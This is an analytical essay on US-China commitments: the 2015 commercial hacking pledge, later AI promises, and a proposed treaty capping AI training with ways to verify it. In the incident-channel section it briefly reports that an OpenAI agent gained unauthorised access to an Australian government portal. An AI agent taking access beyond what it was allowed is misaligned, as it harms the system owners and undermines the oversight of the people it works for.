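On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) puts the pledge near the end of a list that also covers ivory, tourism and an order for 300 Boeing aircraft. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They did not agree on any way to check compliance, and the pledge did not cover hacking each other for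 military and political purposes.

### What FireEye counted

FireEye had software and investigators inside many of the networks the hackers were attacking. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, the groups broke into 262 networks that FireEye knew of, 182 of them American.

According to The Cipher Brief, the number of active operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, and from around two dozen to a handful after the pledge. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* cites a FireEye chart of how many networks, across all countries, the hackers were active in each month. The chart shows more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. An intrusion that lasted half a year would be counted six times.

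Private security executives and American government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye was more cautious because it found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the summit. In the spring of 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye saw no sign that they took any data.

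### Why the hacking fell

By both counts, roughly half of the decline came before the pledge. The Cipher Brief argues that the agreement merely "locked in" a trend, because China had promised to stop doing something it no longer wanted to do. If so, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about easy promises applies, and China's compliance is weak evidence of whether it would keep a harder one.

American pressure may still have contributed to the decline, even though it began before the deal. The Cipher Brief says the trend began years earlier, while FireEye dates the real decline to the middle of 2014, just after the indictments. The threat of sanctions came while hacking was still falling. If Beijing cut back because it feared punishment, the pledge may have been one result of that pressure rather than a separate cause of the decline.

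Xi also had his own reasons to rein in hackers. Some groups that worked for the state also worked for private clients, and some attacked Chinese companies. Xi was cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves, and he wanted the army's hackers under central control. This could explain a gradual decline in hacking from 2014. But the main military reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015, so it can explain only the last part of the decline. FireEye also saw no coordinated change in how the groups operated.

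Changes in targets offer a better test. If the army had simply disciplined its hackers, we might expect less hacking of every kind. But one group that had attacked several American targets stopped doing so while still attacking organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, sometimes through servers in the United States. Segal (2016), in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, notes that the Russian security company Kaspersky saw Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation targets nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016. The shift away from American companies is more consistent with American pressure or the pledge than with general discipline in the army.

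The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could not count the intrusions it missed, and it saw mainly attacks on its own customers, though these included more than half of America's 500 largest companies. But stealth alone could explain the fall from 60 visible operations to five only if the share that FireEye detected had dropped by more than nine-tenths in about two years. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, accepts that his company, FireEye, could have missed some attacks, but thinks theft on the old scale could almost certainly not have escaped every security company and every victim. FireEye also had little reason to exaggerate a decline, because it sold protection from hackers.

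Most plausibly, American pressure and Xi's reforms started the decline in Chinese commercial hacking, the pledge sped it up, and better concealment made it look somewhat larger than it was. Chua (2017) reached a similar view of the pledge in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School. He compared several data sets and found that China made a genuine effort to comply, although the agreement was probably not a turning point.

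### The accusations of 2018 and after

The Cipher Brief warned in 2017 that China had not dismissed its hackers and could resume hacking whenever it chose, perhaps during a trade dispute. In October 2017 the two governments still said they would honour the pledge. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal trade secrets by hacking, and used this finding and complaints about forced technology transfer to justify tariffs. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

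The most detailed accusation came that December, when the Justice Department charged two men with working for a hacking group linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said the group had broken into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses, and used that access to reach those companies' clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 pledge. Britain and several other American allies also condemned it, while China denied the accusations.

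In October 2018 American prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers and hackers of stealing plans for a jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar one. But the prosecutors said the campaign ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge, so these charges are not evidence of a broken promise.

Prosecutors described a looser arrangement in 2020, when they charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from companies around the world for more than a decade, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the Ministry of State Security. The two had allegedly also looked for weaknesses, more recently, at firms developing COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. American officials said China gave such people a safe haven in return for their services. If this is true, China was knowingly supporting commercial theft even when it did not choose the victims.

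Neither government has formally withdrawn from the pledge, but American officials have long treated it as broken. Outside specialists tend to regard it as a temporary success that reduced commercial hacking for two or three years. FireEye's figures support the claim that hacking fell. The claim that the fall was temporary depends more on indictments, which describe particular crimes and do not show whether the total ever returned to its 2013 level. The pledge covers only commercial theft, so it does not apply to several of the most alarming Chinese operations that the United States has since reported, including the hacking of telephone networks and of systems that run ports and power supplies.

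### When a firm's violation becomes the state's

A state can be responsible for what its companies do even if it never told them to do it, but this depends on what it promised. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's total production, whoever owns the factories. The hacking pledge covers only what governments do or knowingly support. The same behaviour by officials can therefore break one and not the other:

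| What the government did | Under the Montreal Protocol | Under the 2015 hacking pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the activity | Breach | Breach |
| Knew about it and helped | Breach | Breach |
| Knew about it and did nothing | Breach | Open to dispute |
| Did not know | Breach | No breach |

China was therefore responsible for stopping the illegal production of CFC-11 even if no official in Beijing knew about it. Other members could ask for the factories to be closed without proving that China's leaders had lied, and China could close them without admitting to a lie. Under the hacking pledge, an American official who complained had to show that the thief was working with the government and that the purpose was commercial. China could answer that the hacker was a criminal, or that the theft was military spying, which the pledge allowed. FireEye acknowledges that some stolen data, such as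 designs for navigation equipment, could be equally useful for military and commercial purposes. The pledge's narrow wording also limits its use against the copying of AI models, since a Chinese company that copied one on its own would not put its government in breach.

Wind carried the CFC-11 to other countries, where China could not suppress the evidence of its production. Scientists from several countries published their measurements and methods, so Chinese experts could check them. But the scientists took about five years to report the increase in emissions and another year to find its main source, and the illegal producers profited throughout. Security companies often noticed hacking sooner, but they could see only the networks they monitored. Victims often kept quiet to protect their reputations, and intelligence agencies kept much of their evidence secret.

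Beijing gave up very little by ending the illegal production of CFC-11, because substitutes were available and the firms that lost money were small and had no powerful defenders. Giving up commercial hacking was also easy in 2015, since Xi already wanted more control over the hackers and avoided sanctions just before his visit. It became harder as the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced technology, because stolen designs were worth more to companies that could no longer buy the products. The threat of American sanctions also lost some of its force from July 2018, when the United States was already punishing China with tariffs and Beijing had less to gain by holding back.

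## What Washington and Beijing have promised each other on AI

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China made four sets of promises about AI. None limits how capable an AI system either country may build. The two governments also held one round of formal talks that produced no promises.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the Geneva talks

Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at a summit in England, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together to understand the risks. The declaration is a political pledge without deadlines or duties, so a country could break it only by refusing to cooperate at all, which would be obvious. At a later summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final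 statement but the United States refused.

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official dialogue on AI to that meeting. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments published separate summaries and set no date for another round, so the talks produced no commitments.

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans sent technical experts to the talks while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The Chinese summary confirms the complaint but also lists officials from the science and industry ministries in the delegation. The talks may also have achieved more than he suggests, since *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with producing a later agreement.

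### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, but both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting, so nobody disputes what the leaders promised.

The United States gave up nothing, because its 2022 nuclear policy review already required a human to take part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China may have given up nothing either, but its statement was new. Six months earlier, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitments made by the United States, Britain and France.

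A country would break this promise by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons without a human order. Its rival would have almost no chance of noticing, since the change would be in software on the country's most secret network. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automatic system that would let a few officers in a bunker launch the country's missiles if its leaders were dead. The Western public learned about it only in 1993, after an American researcher interviewed Russian specialists.

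The promise also covers only the decision to fire. If an AI system misidentified a satellite launch as an attack and issued a warning to a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, both governments would still be keeping the promise, because a human would decide what to do.

### Two versions of the September 2026 agreement

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed the subject again in September, during consultations on trade (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

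| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | To be set up, for SI incidents | To be set up, for AI incidents |

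The versions are so similar that officials probably worked from a shared draft. The White House claimed both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI). Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the phrase the Americans use. The difference hardly matters while the American government uses SI to mean AI in general. But if a later administration went back to the usual meaning of superintelligence, it could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI agent was not an SI incident.

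The two governments disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Chinese officials want something close to global governance. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

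Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Wang said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The White House's description of the dialogue and the channel doesn't mention such an agreement.

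### The incident channel

Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it's unclear what each side would tell the other.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether the channel covered a company's accident, and whether to call at once or wait until they were sure what the agent had taken. The published terms don't require a call or set a deadline for one, so silence would not clearly have been a breach. China might have found the intrusion itself, but it could not easily have proved that Washington knew and kept quiet.

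Calling would also carry risks. The caller admits to a weakness, and the other side may suspect that the supposed accident was an attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the two countries were still setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 19 November, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported that the details would be settled within days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Neither government appears to have announced by the end of the month that the channel was working or that the November round of talks had taken place. If the talks did not take place, the two governments missed the agreement's only deadline.

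### How earlier crisis lines worked

In 1998 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents, and in 2008 they agreed to add a telephone link between their defence ministries. The main problem since then has been unanswered calls.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said the bombing was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry said the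 United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Some calls did get through. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021. Intelligence had suggested that China feared an American attack, and Milley assured Li that none was coming. He already knew Li, which probably helped. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy draw a similar lesson for AI in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

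The calls went unanswered for political rather than technical reasons. Some Chinese officials argue that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Officials also often can't say anything in a crisis until the leadership has settled on a position, and an AI agent could break into thousands of computers in that time.

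The channel might work better for AI incidents that China doesn't blame on the United States. In each of the unanswered cases, China thought the United States had wronged it and refused to talk in protest. Beijing would have more reason to answer if criminals stole a dangerous model or a Chinese company lost control of one.

Military contacts have grown recently. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and others met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries. The two sides are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress is slow because the American administration is divided, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

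### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent is the only public source for the rule that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to in Shenzhen on 19 November, and he described it in several ways in one interview. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human.

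A rule about all military decisions would forbid much more than one about launching major operations. Many American warships carry Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. If Phalanx counts as AI, the first rule would forbid the gun's automatic mode. The second would forbid very little, because a general could order an attack and let AI-controlled drones choose every target.

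In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi only urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Xinhua does describe other matters as agreed, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Xi may have accepted a firmer rule in private, or Bessent may have described a shared sentiment as a rule.

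Even if the text were clear, a breach would be hard to detect. The wreckage of a drone doesn't show whether anyone approved its target. Officers could also satisfy the rule by approving whatever a computer recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way under the pressure of war, unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies.

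The two governments have recently avoided putting such commitments in writing. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, about 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China both declined.

### Why these promises are easy to keep

No head of government wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission, so a promise to prevent that requires little of either side. The other promises also require little. A dialogue takes up a few officials' time, and both sides can gain from it even if it never leads to an agreement. McGuire says that China had long sought a dialogue. Chow (2026) says in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

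The Shenzhen understanding is the one most likely to become inconvenient. Generals want to control their own forces, but they also want those forces to react faster than the enemy's. If taking humans out of decisions began to win battles, keeping a strict version of the promise would mean giving up a military advantage, though Bessent's narrowest version would still require almost no sacrifice.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about easy promises therefore applies to the whole list. If both governments keep all these promises for ten years, we will have learned little about whether they would keep a limit on AI training. We would learn more from a breach, because a government that broke easy promises would be unlikely to keep a hard one.

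Promises that require little can still be useful. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from the two governments, and advises against treating them as negotiations over concessions. Experts who know each other could find it easier, for instance, to agree on what went wrong in an accident.

### McGuire's case against a deal

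McGuire argues that China would be very unlikely to accept real limits on AI, or to keep them if it did. He thinks its leaders care more about catching up with the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. They also distrust arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. McGuire adds that China never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. He also thinks nobody could verify a limit on AI.

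His solution is "maximum pressure". The United States would tighten export controls until China was so far behind that it wanted limits on American AI and feared punishment for cheating. He would limit any dialogue to safety until then. The administration hasn't followed this advice closely, since it discussed AI during trade consultations.

China's record gives him some support. In 1992 it promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, and the next year the United States imposed sanctions after concluding that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan. In September 2015, Xi and Obama held a press conference to announce their pledge on commercial hacking, and Xi said there that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles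 there. China replied that its deployments were defensive. Like the Shenzhen understanding, Xi's assurance was spoken and its key word had no agreed meaning, so the two governments could argue indefinitely over whether China had broken it.

But China has accepted limits and inspections outside AI. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to cap the forces they kept within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to inspect one another. It has also received hundreds of inspections under the ban on chemical weapons. These agreements were probably easy for China to accept, because it had no plans to invade Russia and little use for chemical weapons, but they show that it doesn't reject inspection on principle.

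China has also had a nuclear crisis. In 1969, after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack Chinese nuclear sites, and that October most of China's leaders left Beijing for fear of a strike. The two countries took nearly three decades to agree on limits at the border, so McGuire may be right that China drew different lessons from danger. If he is, we shouldn't expect a frightening AI accident to make Beijing negotiate either.

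The weakest part of McGuire's argument is the claim that a larger American lead would get China to negotiate. China has been far behind in nuclear weapons for six decades and gives this as a reason to refuse limits. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. Japan's acceptance of a smaller fleet in 1922 fits his theory better, though fear of being outbuilt was only one of its reasons. A larger lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits on itself, and China would be unlikely to sign an agreement without such limits.

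Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, that prediction had failed by November. But the promise he described is unwritten and China has not publicly confirmed it, so it is a poor test of the prediction.

### How Beijing explains itself

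Chinese officials say they want AI under control. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. China's official guidance on AI safety, updated that September, lists the risk that humans lose control of AI. Some leading Chinese scientists go further. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest award, joined Western researchers in proposing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

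This is evidence that people close to the Chinese government take the dangers seriously, a point McGuire's account largely leaves out. It's weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits, since scientists don't set policy and officials in both countries speak in favor of safety.

On chips, Chinese accounts partly confirm what McGuire says. After the new American rules on rented chips, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States must deal with the sources of friction it has introduced. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should discuss joint safety measures with a government trying to slow China's whole industry. McGuire sees the same demand as proof that China isn't serious about safety, and the behaviour in Geneva fits both readings.

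### Chinese doubts about American promises

China also has reasons to doubt American promises. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Ten years later, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island. The United States says its promise depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement with Taiwan, but China regards the promise as broken. The dispute closely resembles the one over the Spratlys, with the roles reversed.

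In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which China had helped to negotiate, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Obama and Xi jointly announced in 2016 that their countries were joining the Paris climate agreement, but the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It also withdrew from the missile treaties with Russia. Few of these exits broke the terms of the agreement. But if China slowed its AI work for two years under a deal and a new American president then withdrew, China could not get the two years back, even if the deal allowed withdrawal.

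The doubts are also convenient for Beijing, which can cite American withdrawals to justify refusing limits it never wanted. Some American promises have lasted, and the United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for 30 years under seven presidents. But the Senate had approved that treaty by 88 votes to 2, and no legislature has voted on any of the American promises to China on AI. The Shenzhen understanding rests on one official's recollection of a conversation. Trump and Xi could at least put that understanding in writing when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

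## A proposed limit on AI training, and whether cheating would be seen in time

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that would bar the United States and China from training another AI model as large as the ones their companies already sell. The researchers want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, but their draft is detailed enough to examine whether each country could catch the other cheating in time.

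### What the draft would forbid

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The limit of 10²⁴ is low. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times as much. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Anyone can download many of these models, so no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using them but restricts further training. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

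A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be on site. The developer would have to show them all its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared building within 120 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

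The most unusual part of the proposal would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, lets developers train it outside monitored buildings, or improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. Other countries would be under pressure to join because non-members could not buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that a deal between the two countries alone would hold for only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

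### Breaches and withdrawal

A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council must decide by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Other governments would find a veto suspicious, but they still wouldn't know what was in the building.

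If a country kept cheating, the others could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to retaliate against such an attack. Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons, and it's hard to believe that it would keep its promise not to retaliate if an American missile destroyed one of its data centres. The evidence of cheating might also be wrong, as was the evidence about Iraq's mobile laboratories in 2003.

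A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, twice the notice required by the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues did not readily find a precedent for that, and a government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

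### Ways to check compliance

Inspectors would have two jobs. They would need to confirm that the chips they know about are doing only what their owners say, and that there aren't many chips they don't know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been through peer review, describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. With the inventories and inspectors in the draft treaty, the options look like this:

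| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registers | Who bought chips and where they should be | Usable now, if governments and companies open their records |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Usable now |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large sites, but not what their chips calculate | In use |
| Sensors and devices attached to chips | Whether activity matches what the owner declared | Needs development |
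| Records made by the chips themselves | Which programs ran | Some features exist, but not secure enough against a state |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and secret research | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Chip inventories may be the most important layer of verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. If monitors tracked every new chip, a cheat would have only old ones, which typically last just a few years. China's own chip industry makes this harder, since Beijing would have to let foreigners into the factories it is building to escape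 foreign control.

Chips already in circulation are harder to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do much better. But even a 99.9% complete inventory would miss about 20,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and official sales records won't show where those are.

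Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can do what researchers call compute accounting. The owner lists what each chip did, the inspectors check the list, and both work out how much computing is left unexplained. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. In 90 days they can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors must account for about 97% of that. At a site with 100,000 chips they must account for 99.7%, so a power meter with an error of a few per cent would not be enough by itself.

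Inspectors could check part of the list by repeating some of the work on computers that both countries trust, but nobody has built such computers yet. A simpler method is to fit cables too slow for large training runs, since chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

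Most of the technical methods are years away. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chips that could be monitored securely from a distance, and expected the work to take another two to five years. Until then, their draft relies on on-site inspectors. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This makes it possible to check a limit with today's tools, but switching off chips could be very expensive for companies that depend on them.

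People can reveal violations that instruments miss. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that required them to keep a breach secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so intelligence agencies might notice if many of them disappeared into a government project. But disclosure can take years. It took 16 years for a senior insider to defect from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

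### Who would do the inspecting

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, 95% of the inspectors came from the other party. In treaties with many members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. Institutions were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run all day.

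The draft AI treaty combines both patterns. Its technical body would run the cameras and registers, while American and Chinese officials inspected each other's sites and drew their own conclusions. This makes sense for an agreement that depends on two rivals but needs many members. The draft also forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other national monitoring. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala data come from treaties between two countries, and the study says that providing for such monitoring in a treaty with many members would be novel. But Scher and colleagues point out that the 1996 nuclear test ban, which isn't in force, has similar language.

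The counts show what governments have agreed to, not whether it worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI differs from the older cases. A nerve agent like sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. International weapons inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the engineers who could best understand a frontier training run may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

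The study's most useful suggestion is that unusual readings should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments have often been unwilling to demand one when the suspect had a powerful friend. Under the draft AI treaty, the suspect might be the United States or China, the two powers on the council. An automatic trigger would solve this problem only if both gave up their vetoes over it in advance.

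### A hidden training run

Now suppose that a government has kept some chips off the register, and that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The time it needs is

days = FLOP in the training run / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Undeclared chips | Electricity (megawatts) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
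| 1,000 | 1.5 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 15 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 150 | 7 hours | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues get times about two and a half times shorter, because they assume that developers would use faster, less precise arithmetic.

With 10,000 chips, a cheat could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less time than the draft gives a government to answer a question, so inspectors would probably never stop such a run. The cheat would gain very little from it, though, because anyone can already download a more capable model. It matters more whether inspectors could stop a run big enough to change the balance between the two countries. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of Grok 4's, is a better test, but even that might be too small to put a country ahead in late 2026.

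On 10,000 chips that run takes four years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site of this size, but it might not stand out. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and most of their work is unrelated to training AI. If a country had 200 such buildings and one of them hid the chips, inspecting 20 at random in a year would give a 10% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need a lead from a sales record or an insider. They would have a reasonable chance of getting one in four years, but the Soviet biological programme lasted four times as long before anyone exposed it.

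The training run takes only 145 days on 100,000 chips, but the site is easier to see because it uses as much electricity as a small city and needs its own substation. If the cheating country built the site after signing the treaty, satellites would probably show the construction long before the training began. The worst case is a site that was already running when the treaty took effect and that the other country had never identified.

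The draft's targets for finding such sites call for governments to have every group of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These are goals for governments that have prepared in advance and are searching their own territory in good faith, not estimates of how long it would take to find a site that a government was hiding. If the search took 100 days, the other country would have 45 days left to respond to a run that began when the treaty did. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly, but the other country could attack the site or resume its own training.

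Because the treaty leaves chips in place, a rival could respond quickly to cheating by resuming training, but either country could also break out of the treaty quickly by seizing control of its monitored sites. Scher and colleagues considered having everyone destroy their chips and shut the factories that make them. A country that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose all the harmless uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

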